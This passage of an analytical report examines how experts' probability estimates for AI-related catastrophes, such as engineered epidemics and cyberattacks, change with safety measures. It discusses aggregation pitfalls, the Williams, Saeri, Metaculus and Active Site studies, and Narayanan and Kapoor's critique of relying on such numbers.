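Answers often move closer together when people revise them, but this doesn't by itself show that the answers have improved. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed notably after respondents saw the results of a trial and one another's forecasts. Because they saw both, we can't tell how much each influenced their revisions. Researchers should publish the answers from before and after the discussion, along with people's reasons for changing them.

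### Combining the experts' answers

A group can settle on one number by talking, or the researcher can calculate one from the individual answers. *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* calls the first approach behavioural and the second mathematical. With a mathematical method, the result can depend heavily on whether the researcher combines the risks or the shifts. Suppose three experts answer as follows:

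| | Risk without audits | Risk with audits | Reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 points | 50% |
| Second expert | 10% | 2% | 8 points | 80% |
| Third expert | 30% | 28% | 2 points | 7% |
| Median | 10% | 2% | 2 points | 50% |

The median (middle) answer for the risk falls from 10% to 2%, a difference of 8 points, but the median of the three individual reductions is only 2 points. Both median risks happen to come from the second expert, who is by far the most optimistic about audits.

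The median estimate can move in the opposite direction from most experts' estimates. Suppose two experts expect a measure to lower the risk, one from 10% to 9% and the other from 20% to 19%, while a third expects it to raise the risk from 5% to 15%. The median risk rises from 10% to 15%, although two of the three experts think the measure helps.

Means don't have this problem with absolute reductions. In the table, the mean risk falls from about 13.7% to 10.2%, and the mean of the individual reductions is also 3.5 points. But the mean gives more weight to extreme answers, and the second expert alone accounts for three-quarters of the total reduction. McCaslin and colleagues accepted this when they averaged how informative each expert found a question, reasoning that an apparent outlier in a small group may represent a real faction among experts generally.

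For relative reductions, the choice matters even with means. The three relative reductions average 46%, but the mean risk falls by only 26%, because the third expert has the highest baseline and expects audits to do almost nothing. A policymaker who wants to know how much the group's average risk would fall needs the 26% figure, while someone who wants a typical expert's view of audits might prefer the median relative reduction, which is 50%.

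The calculation is even harder if different experts answer different questions. McCaslin and colleagues gave each of their AI experts a random selection of questions to save time. Comparing the group's average baseline with the average conditional forecast would have mixed the effect of an event with differences between the people who were asked about it. For a diagram of the group's views, they instead took the average factor by which each event changed the respondents' own estimates, and multiplied the whole group's average baseline of 17% by that factor.

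## What have studies of probability changes found?

Researchers have rarely asked experts for the probability of a harmful event with and without a safety measure, and when they did, they usually asked about several measures at once. The clearest result is from the biological risk study by Williams and colleagues, in which the median expert thought a package of safeguards would remove about two-thirds of the risk of a major epidemic in a world where AI had made a biological attack much easier.

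### Safeguards against a human-caused epidemic

Between December 2024 and February 2025, Williams and colleagues questioned 46 specialists and 22 superforecasters about a possible human-caused epidemic in 2028 with more than 100,000 deaths. Twenty-seven of the specialists reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and the rest in one or the other.

In one scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza virus, and the participants estimated the risk with and without two kinds of safeguard. Under the AI safeguards, frontier models must be proprietary, so nobody can download and modify them, and companies protect them against jailbreaking. Under the biology safeguards, major economies require companies that sell synthetic nucleic acids to screen their customers and orders.

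| Situation | Median specialist's risk for 2028 |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesize influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with both kinds of safeguard | 0.4% |

The safeguards lower the risk by 0.85 percentage points, a relative reduction of 68%. If these figures are right, the safeguards would prevent at least 850 expected deaths in 2028 (0.85% of 100,000). They also remove 89% of the risk that AI added (0.85 of 0.95 points), but anyone quoting that percentage should explain that it leaves out the risk that existed without the new capability. In a milder scenario, where AI enables 10% of non-experts to synthesize the virus, the safeguards also bring the risk close to the original 0.3%.

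In another scenario, AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and the median specialist's estimate rises to 1.5%. TIME reported this increase and then wrote that safeguards could bring the risk back down to 0.4%, but that figure comes from the influenza scenario, where the risk without safeguards was 1.25%. Subtracting 0.4% from 1.5% to get a reduction of 1.1 points therefore mixes two scenarios. The article also called the figures averages, although they are medians.

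Most participants had not expected AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. According to TIME, the Forecasting Research Institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their estimates as they said they would.

### Which safeguard does the work?

The 0.4% is a forecast for the whole package, and experts with very different beliefs about its parts could give the same number. For example, an expert might think that the AI safeguards and the screening are equally effective and work independently. Each would then leave about 57% of the risk, because 1.25% × 0.566 × 0.566 = 0.4%. Either one alone would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.71%. The first to be adopted would remove 0.54 percentage points, and the second would remove only 0.31, because less risk would be left.

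A colleague who thought that all of the reduction came from screening and none from the AI safeguards would also answer 0.4%. This matters because the parts of the package impose different burdens and have different opponents. Requiring frontier models to be proprietary would end the release of open models at the frontier, while screening mainly burdens the companies that sell nucleic acids. A government that wanted to adopt only screening could not tell from the 0.4% how much of the 0.85-point reduction it would achieve.

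The 0.4% may reflect both the effect of the safeguards and what compulsory screening would indicate about the world, such as unusually careful governments or a recent serious attack. Both answers assume the same level of AI capability, but these other conditions could still differ between them.

Experts are also very uncertain about the size of the risk. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) asked six subject experts and five superforecasters about a narrower event, an epidemic caused by a lone attacker or a very small group. Their median estimate was 0.1% a year, rising to 0.6% if AI became good enough to coach attackers and nobody took further precautions. But the typical respondent's 90% range ran from 0.01% to 1% for the lower estimate and from 0.1% to 3.3% for the higher one. Righetti also worked on the study by Williams and colleagues, so the two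 studies are not independent.

Righetti's increase comes from AI capability rather than from a change in safeguards, but the wide ranges also make the benefit of safeguards uncertain. A package that removes 68% of the risk would lower it by 0.07 percentage points if the risk is 0.1%, and by 2.2 percentage points if the risk is 3.3%.

### Twenty-four risks with and without mitigations

Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study covered far more risks in much less detail. Its 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

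For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that the risk could cause over the next five years. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or intangible damage on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. The experts did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to address the risks.

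The table shows the mean probability of catastrophe for five of the risks. The reductions are calculated from rounded figures, so the relative ones could be off by a few percentage points.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 10 points | 44% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% | 9 points | 43% |
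| Power centralization | 18% | 11% | 7 points | 39% |
| AI misalignment | 17% | 9% | 8 points | 47% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 10 points | 58% |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether the harm comes from misuse, misalignment or accident. "Competitive dynamics" covers developers or states that race each other and release unsafe systems as a result. The experts expected mitigations to lower each risk by about 10 percentage points, which is 44% of the risk from dangerous capabilities and 58% of the risk from competitive dynamics. If the estimates are right, mitigations would prevent about as many catastrophes of each kind, but more of the risk from dangerous capabilities would remain.

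Saeri and colleagues warn against overinterpreting the larger absolute reductions, because risks that start higher can fall further. If mitigations removed 45% of every risk, a 20% risk would fall by 9 percentage points and a 10% risk by 4.5, even though the mitigations worked equally well on both. The larger reductions may also mean that experts think those risks are easier to reduce, or that work on them has already begun. Saeri and colleagues say their study design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

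Relative reductions partly correct for headroom, meaning that a risk with a lower starting probability has less room to fall. Competitive dynamics started lower than dangerous capabilities and still fell by as many percentage points, so headroom can't explain the difference in their relative reductions. Chance might explain it, because the 95% confidence intervals for the business-as-usual estimates overlap (12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics and 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities), and the groups of experts who rated the two risks were not the same.

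### A package that each expert filled in

Saeri and colleagues left the mitigations vague because they worried that a more specific version, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, would tie people to a number when even experts would not know what it meant in practice. As a result, when an expert expects only a 2-point fall, readers can't tell whether the expert pictured a weak package, such as voluntary guidelines, or pictured strict laws and doubted they would work. These views have opposite implications for a legislator considering strict laws.

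The package probably also changed from one risk to the next. Someone might imagine an agreement to slow down when thinking about racing between developers, and better security when thinking about cyberattacks. So the 58% and the 44% may reflect different policies as well as different risks.

The difference between the scenarios was statistically significant for all 24 risks, which is good evidence that the experts consistently gave lower estimates with mitigations. This is not surprising, because the mitigation scenario describes people making cost-effective efforts to address the risk, and it would be odd to answer that such efforts do nothing or make things worse.

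We also can't add the reductions together. The five in the table sum to 44 points, but the categories overlap. An AI system that helps a terrorist make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons, and its developer might have released it because of a race with other developers. Preventing that one attack would lower three of the estimates. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the probability of at least one catastrophe of any kind, so we don't know how much mitigations would reduce it.

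Even with mitigations, the experts estimated at least a 5% probability of catastrophe from each of the 24 risks. Five were above 10%: the first three in the table, plus environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. One expert argued that power centralization is especially hard to reduce because the companies that develop AI are often the best placed to capture its benefits, and technical safeguards do not change that.

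### Small changes in mean severity

Saeri and colleagues also report that mitigations lowered the mean severity of the risks by between 0.36 and 0.53 on a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). This is compatible with a 44% fall in the probability of catastrophe, even though it looks modest by comparison, because the mean depends on how the levels are numbered.

The natural way to get a mean from the experts' answers is to multiply the number of each level by its probability and add the results. Here is an invented example for a risk like weapons and cyberattacks:

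| Level of harm | Number | Business as usual | With mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 1 | 5% | 10% |
| Minor | 2 | 14% | 21% |
| Substantial | 3 | 30% | 33% |
| Severe | 4 | 30% | 24% |
| Catastrophic | 5 | 21% | 12% |
| Mean severity | | 3.48 | 3.07 |

The mean falls by 0.41, or about 12%, while the probability of catastrophe falls by 43%. The harm levels are numbered in equal steps, but deaths rise much faster from one level to the next. In the study, substantial harm meant 1 to 99 casualties, severe harm meant up to 1 million deaths, and catastrophic harm meant more than that. If every catastrophe in the example killed 1 million people, every severe event killed 1,000, and the lower levels killed almost nobody, expected deaths would fall from about 210,300 to 120,200, which is also 43%. For anyone who cares mainly about deaths, the probability of catastrophe is more informative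 than the mean, which greatly understates the benefit.

The same fall in the mean could come from mitigations that don't make catastrophe less likely. If 30 percentage points moved from substantial to minor and 11 from minor to negligible, the mean would again fall by 0.41, but the probability of catastrophe would still be 21%. We therefore can't compare the falls of 0.36 to 0.53 with a risk shift from another study, or use them to rank mitigations.

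### Comparing the epidemic study with the Delphi study

The experts in the Delphi study expected mitigations to lower the risk from weapons and cyberattacks by 9 percentage points, more than ten times the 0.85 points in the epidemic study. The relative reduction was smaller, though, at 43% compared with 68%. The absolute reductions differ mainly because the baselines do. The baseline risk in the epidemic study was 1.25%, so mitigations could not lower it by more than 1.25 points.

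The baselines differ partly because the studies covered different periods. Williams and colleagues asked about one year, and Saeri and colleagues asked about five. If the epidemic risk stayed at 1.25% a year for five years, the chance of at least one epidemic would be about 6.1%. Safeguards would lower it to about 2.0%, a reduction of 4.1 percentage points, which is about half the reduction in the Delphi study.

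The studies also estimate the probability of different events. The Delphi study would count losses of $100 billion as a catastrophe even with no deaths, and its category includes cyberattacks and autonomous weapons as well as biology. The averages differ too. Saeri and colleagues report means, which a worried minority can raise, while Williams and colleagues report medians. Saeri and colleagues add that experts who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may be more concerned than their colleagues.

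The two sets of answers can both be correct despite these differences. But a policymaker who saw only the absolute reductions might conclude that vague "pragmatic mitigations" are ten times as effective as specific biological safeguards, which neither group of experts claimed.

### A workshop on specific policies

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute held a two-day workshop in 2023 on a question closer to what a legislator needs answered. About 20 forecasters and subject experts considered which policies would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI. The organizers first described four possible worlds in 2030, which differed in how fast AI developed and how much labs and countries cooperated. The experts then identified developments that would make each one more likely, and the organizers wrote questions about US government policies and agreements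 between labs that might affect those developments.

This approach has the advantage that the policies are specific and the outcomes come soon enough to check. For policies on AI hardware, for example, the forecasters estimated the chance that more than ten actors would be at the forefront of transformative AI in 2030. An actor counts as being at the forefront if it has carried out a training run within a factor of ten of the computing power behind the first transformative system. The median forecast was 51% with the policies and 68% without them.

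To convert a 17-point change in the chance of having more than ten leading actors into a change in risk, someone has to estimate how much the number of actors matters. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% with more than ten leading actors and at 8% with fewer. The 17-point change would then change the risk by 0.17 × 2 = 0.34 percentage points. An expert who thinks a few dominant companies are more dangerous than many would get a result with the opposite sign from the same forecasts. Metaculus also notes that hardware policies have important effects besides changing the number of actors, so this calculation would be incomplete.

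On average, only five or six people answered each question, and Metaculus describes the results as having "low to moderate resilience", meaning that more thought or information could easily change them. One person's absence can also shift the median of such a small group. If five forecasters answered 30%, 45%, 51%, 75% and 80%, the median would be 51%, but without the middle forecaster it would be 60%. That difference is half as large as the change forecast for the hardware policies.

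### Risk shifts from faster AI progress

Some studies report changes in probability that are unrelated to safety measures but easily confused with their effects. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from the ninth wave of its regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, conducted in May and June 2026. One question was about a catastrophe caused by AI in which more than 10% of the world's population die within five years. The experts answered it for a world where AI progress is slow and AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for one where progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans.

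| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 8 points |

The last row compares a world where AI progress is slow with one where it is rapid, but the experts did not estimate the value of slowing AI down. Progress could be slow because the technology turns out to be hard, which would make the world safer without any policy. A law to slow progress might also push development to other countries or cause a rush when it expired, and the comparison leaves out these side effects.

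The estimates in both columns also account for whatever governance the experts expect. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time for policy and society to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to trigger protective laws before anything killed 10% of the population. Their estimates for rapid progress are therefore lower than they would be if governments did nothing, but we can't tell by how much.

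The survey includes an estimate of how likely a government restriction on AI releases is, but not of how much it would reduce risk. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. In June 2026, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to two of Anthropic's models, but this did not count because Anthropic had already released them. A forecast of how governance would change risk needs both estimates. For example, if a restriction would cut a 1% risk to 0.8%, a 50% chance of one would lower the expected risk by 0.1 percentage points.

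Another survey result suggests that the Delphi study's baselines are high. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a 21% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from weapons and cyberattacks alone, even though their threshold was 1 million deaths rather than 50. Their definition also covered intangible harms, and a product of medians is only a rough guide, but it's hard to see how both panels could be right. If the lower baseline is closer to the truth, mitigations that remove 43% of the risk would reduce it by far less than 9 percentage points.

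### Are there numbers for single practices?

No study appears to have asked experts how much third-party audits, staged deployment or red teaming would change the probability of a defined harm. Saeri and colleagues suggest a separate Delphi study on how effective and how practical individual mitigations are, which could fill part of this gap.

The closest study for audits is RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, an expert elicitation about laws and policies that might give developers an incentive to prevent catastrophes. Mandatory audits and mandatory safety standards were among the least promising options. Voluntary standards and incentives to find and disclose risks did best. But the participants judged how desirable and feasible each option was, and they became more sceptical about the feasibility of most options as the exercise went on. An audit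 law could do badly on these criteria because Congress is unlikely to pass it, even if it would greatly reduce the risk once passed.

In *Competitive Compliance*, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) cite an analysis, mainly about the United Kingdom, which found that screening orders for synthetic DNA brings about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. They expect a broadly similar result in the United States. This ratio helps a government decide whether to pay for screening, but it doesn't show how much screening lowers the risk of an epidemic. Suppose screening costs £10 million a year and so brings £35 million in benefits. To produce that benefit, it would have to lower the annual risk by 0.01 percentage points if the epidemic would cost £350 billion, or by 0.1 points if it would cost £35 billion.

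Risk models could eventually supply estimates for single practices. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, from the nonprofit SaferAI, multiplies four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. If 100 groups each attempt five cyberattacks a year, 2% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs $10 million, the expected damage is $100 million a year. If experts estimate that audits would cut the success rate to 1.5% by leading developers to fix weaknesses, the expected damage falls to $75 million. Customer screening would instead reduce the number of groups with access to a capable AI model, so the same risk model could compare the two practices by their effect on expected damage.

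So far, the SaferAI researchers have used their method to estimate how much risk AI adds, not how much a governance practice removes. They describe quantitative risk modelling for AI as at an early stage, and because few experts are available to them, they are testing whether language models can stand in for experts. They also limit the method to harms with a traceable sequence of events, such as a cyberattack, and do not claim that it works for more diffuse harms, such as disruption of the labour market. A model of this kind would therefore be little help in choosing between practices for inequality and unemployment, one of the five risks that stayed above 10% in the Delphi study.

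## How far can stated probability changes be trusted?

Nobody can check a risk shift directly, because only one of the two worlds it compares happens. Suppose an expert says that mandatory audits would cut the probability of an attack from 2% to 1.5%, and legislators then make audits mandatory. We will find out whether an attack happens with audits, but not whether one would have happened without them. Even the outcome we see is weak evidence about the expert's estimate, because an attack is unlikely in either case.

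Actuaries can test a model of flood risk against flood records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out that nobody can test models of AI catastrophe this way, because no such catastrophe has happened and the models are meant to help prevent one. The closest available test is to check forecasts of related events that did happen.

### A trial with both worlds in it

A randomized trial comes closest to showing both worlds, because one group gets the treatment and a similar group does not. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that the nonprofit Active Site ran in the summer of 2025 to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work out a series of tasks for themselves. They randomly assigned 77 people to use AI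 models and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The main outcome was the share of each group that completed three core tasks, which together model the process of making a virus.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 forecasters to predict the results before they were known. The table shows the median forecasts and the differences and ratios calculated from them. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups.

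| | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.8 |

The median forecast implied that about 21 of the AI group's 77 members would finish. Only four did, which is too few to explain by chance. The forecast for the internet group was closer, implying that about nine would finish when five did.

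The difference between the groups is the closest result here to a change in risk. Because so few people finished, the results are compatible with AI lowering the success rate by up to about 10 percentage points or raising it by up to about 7. That rules out the 15-point gain implied by the forecasters' medians, but not their relative gain of 2.3 times, which falls within Hong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, though it might have made no difference. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reasonably concludes that the main result gives "some confidence there was not a large effect".

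Superforecasters came closest to both groups' success rates and virologists were furthest off, even though virologists know the work best. But the ratio between the virologists' two forecasts, 1.3, was closer to the actual ratio than the superforecasters' 2.0. The virologists greatly overestimated how well novices in both groups would do, and these errors partly cancelled out when one forecast was divided by the other. Similarly, an expert whose baseline risk estimate is far too high could still be about right on the proportion of risk that a safeguard removes.

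The ranking of the groups is also noisy. None of the comparisons that the Forecasting Research Institute tested was statistically significant, although the order stayed the same in more than three-quarters of its random resamples of the forecasters. In a larger test, superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well. In 2022, 169 of them took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered risks from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored their answers to 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

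### What the forecasters did with the result

The forecasters in the Active Site study had also estimated the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and 9 raised it. The median fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

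A fall of only a third in the estimated outbreak risk can be reasonable, even though most of the forecasters had been badly wrong about the trial. The outbreak question included accidental releases, which don't depend on novices with AI models. The forecasters also expected AI to improve, and predicted that 11% of an AI group would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2030. And they had never expected outbreak risk to rise in proportion to novices' success. When asked to imagine a new trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without, they gave a median outbreak risk of 0.7%, compared with 0.3% if AI made no such difference. If a fivefold rise in success roughly doubles the risk, a fall of a third is a sensible response to learning that the success rate was about a fifth of what the median forecaster had expected. Their answers are fairly consistent with each other, though they could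 still all be wrong.

The trial covers only one route to harm. A researcher who helped run it warns, in reflections published by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR (2026), that such trials may understate what AI can do outside the laboratory, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to ask for help with an experiment. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found that the 2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. Forecasts that were too high for the models of mid-2025 may therefore prove accurate for later models.

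### A date missed by years

In the biological risk study by Williams and colleagues, forecasters made the opposite mistake. Most expected AI to match a top team of virologists on the written troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, most of the experts expected the capabilities in the study to arrive between 2030 and 2040. The institute also says AI has probably already reached a second capability, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

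Participants in the 2022 tournament made the same kind of error. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI scored significantly higher than they had expected on three benchmarks, and that superforecasters underestimated AI progress the most. On the laboratory trial, however, superforecasters came closest.

So forecasters have expected too little of AI on written tests and too much of it in the laboratory. Because they have erred in both directions, we can't tell which way a new estimate is likely to be wrong, and we can't correct for the errors with a simple rule such as halving every estimate. Both mistakes could come from assuming that only a model with real laboratory understanding could pass the virology test. An expert who assumes this will expect a pass to come late, and will expect a model that passes to be very useful to a novice.

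This is a particular problem for conditional forecasts. The median expert in Williams and colleagues' survey gave a baseline epidemic risk of 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI passed the test. AI then passed it. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the Active Site panel later in 2025, the median estimate for a similar but slightly broader event was still 0.3%. The panels were different, and some members of the second may not have known about the test result. Still, experts who say that an event would raise their estimate fivefold may not raise it when the event happens. Surveying the original experts again would be a fairer check.

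### The objection to using the numbers at all

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability that AI causes human extinction. Most of their argument would also apply to estimates of a safeguard's effect. They argue that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so if it relies on a forecast, the forecaster has to be able to justify the number. They consider three ways of justifying it and reject each.

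A forecaster can argue from past cases, as insurers do with car accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor say that human extinction caused by AI has no suitable set of past cases (a reference class). People have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that similarity to past events is a matter of degree. Forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks therefore have a better basis than forecasts of extinction, because epidemics, laboratory accidents and cyberattacks have all happened before.

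The second way is to calculate the number from a theory. Scientists can estimate the risk from huge asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that links size to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI risk depends on technology and governance, for which nobody has a comparable theory. Some harms do have explicit models, though. Righetti calculates that the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI enabled another 10% of people with science degrees to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan attacks. Someone who doubts the result can see which assumption to dispute, and trials like Active Site's can provide evidence on some of them. But many of the inputs are still judgements, so such a model has a much weaker basis than the asteroid estimates.

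That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as guesses. They point to the range of answers in the 2022 tournament. After participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to be visible on the chart.

The usual reply is that the disagreement would exist anyway, and that people notice it only when they use numbers. One person may call a risk of 1 in 1,000 "negligible", while another may use the word for 1 in a million. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group's median forecast was 20% and the sceptics' was 0.12%, yet many sceptics regarded their own forecasts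 as worryingly high. If the two groups had used only words, they might have seemed much closer. This is a good argument for using numbers in a discussion, but it doesn't give a government a reason to trust any particular estimate.

### Can a good record vouch for a forecaster?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record at forecasting elections or wars, which people often accept in place of an explanation, is no evidence of skill at forecasting AI catastrophes. They add that overestimating rare events barely affects a forecaster's score. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who also knows it but never answers below 1%. Using the logarithmic score, a standard way of grading forecasts, they calculate that it would take around a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

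That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, about events of every probability. If both answered the same questions, all about events with a true probability below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough. Researchers could then find out who overestimates the probability of rare events in general. They still couldn't tell whether that person also overestimates the probability of AI catastrophes, so this doesn't answer the more basic objection that a good record in one field may not carry over to another.

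Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and people worried about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also discourages very low estimates, because anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens gets an infinitely bad score. They argue that uncertain forecasters will therefore choose the higher end of their range. They explain more exactly in a footnote that the score rewards forecasters for reporting the mean. If an expert thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%, the mean is about 0.5%. That is near the top of her range, but it is also the right number for calculating expected deaths, so reporting it is not obviously a bias.

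Narayanan and Kapoor leave out reasons why estimates might be too low, on the grounds that those who want to restrict freedom must justify their numbers. This is a view about who should carry the burden of proof, not evidence that the numbers are inflated. One reader asked how, if forecasts are so unreliable, they can be confident that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

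Checking probabilities for coherence and revising them as evidence arrives help little with extinction estimates, because coherent answers can be wrong and there is little evidence that would make people revise. After eight weeks of discussion in the *Roots of Disagreement* project, the concerned group's median had fallen from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Revision works better where researchers can run experiments. In the Active Site study, 35 of the 65 forecasters changed their outbreak estimate after a single trial.

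Another reader objected that AI has no clear baseline without safety measures, because companies make their products controllable in order to sell them. This problem matters more for risk shifts, because to judge a policy we need to know what would happen without it. The reader concluded that probabilities are useless here, which seems too strong. A question about a single audit law needs only a description of the world without that law, and companies can make their products controllable with or without it.

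Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful, companies may find risk estimates helpful, and anyone who publishes an estimate should explain the process and evidence behind it. They want governments to choose policies that help across a range of possible risks. But to know whether a policy does that, a government needs some idea of the range and of how much the policy would change the risk at each end. Their objection is convincing against using one extinction probability to justify a costly restriction, but weaker against a range of estimates for a specific harm, with reasons given.

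### How the questions distort the answers

A probability can look more exact than the judgement behind it. In the epidemic study, the median risk with safeguards was 0.4%, which implies that safeguards remove 68% of the risk. Few people could defend choosing 0.4% over 0.5%, yet a median of 0.5% would have lowered that figure to 60%. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* warned that adding detail to a model can also create a false sense of accuracy when the inputs are poorly grounded.

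Readers may also interpret the same number very differently. Narayanan and Kapoor mention Lina Khan, who as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of AI doom at only 15%. They would use that label only for someone whose estimate was about a thousand times lower.

An expert who answers both questions may anchor on her baseline or feel pressure to show some effect, and these biases work in opposite directions. Suppose two experts both give a baseline of 2%:

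| | Risk she really expects with the measure | Answer she gives | True relative reduction | Measured relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the measure is very effective, but anchors | 1% | 1.5% | 50% | 25% |
| Thinks it does nothing, but feels she should show an effect | 2% | 1.8% | 0% | 10% |

Together, the two biases would make very different safeguards look alike, because a strong one would seem weaker than the expert believes and a useless one would seem worth having. It is hard to tell how large either bias is. The 30 forecasters who left their outbreak estimate unchanged after the trial evidently didn't feel obliged to change it, but they may have been anchored to their earlier answer. Researchers could measure the pressure to report a change by including a placebo, such as a rule about the format of companies' annual reports. If experts say that this rule would cut the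 risk of an epidemic by 5%, then an estimate of 5% for a real safeguard is weak evidence that it works.

Experts can also anchor on published numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor worry that future forecasters will start from the 2022 tournament's medians and make only small adjustments, so that estimates converge without new evidence. The Active Site panel's 0.3% matches the baseline that Williams and colleagues already published for a similar event. The panel may have reached that figure independently, or some members may have remembered it.

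### A median with a wide spread

The Active Site panel's median estimate of outbreak risk was 0.3%, but a quarter of the forecasters gave 0.005% or less and a quarter gave 1% or more. The upper quartile was therefore 200 times the lower one.

Whether this matters depends on the decision. Suppose a safeguard would remove two-thirds of the risk of an outbreak that kills 100,000 people, and a government is willing to spend $10 million to prevent one expected death.

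| Forecaster | Risk without the safeguard | Expected deaths prevented each year | Worth spending each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 0.005% | 3 | $33 million |
| Median | 0.3% | 200 | $2 billion |
| Upper quartile | 1% | 667 | $6.7 billion |

At least three-quarters of the panel should think the safeguard worthwhile if it costs $20 million a year, despite their disagreement. At $500 million a year, whether it is worthwhile depends on which panelists the government believes, and quoting the median would hide that.

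Estimates can vary as much between panels as within one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from the 2022 tournament to estimate the risk from genetically engineered pathogens if science enters a more dangerous period. The annual risk of human extinction rises to 0.0002% using the superforecasters' forecasts and to 0.0228%, about a hundred times as much, using the subject experts'.

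Sometimes a policymaker only needs to rank interventions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that two risk models can give different estimates of the total damage and still rank interventions in the same order. Two experts with baselines of 0.005% and 1% could both think that screening removes more of the risk than audits do. Their agreement would help a government decide how to spend a fixed sum, but not how large that sum should be.

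### Scoring the parts that can be scored

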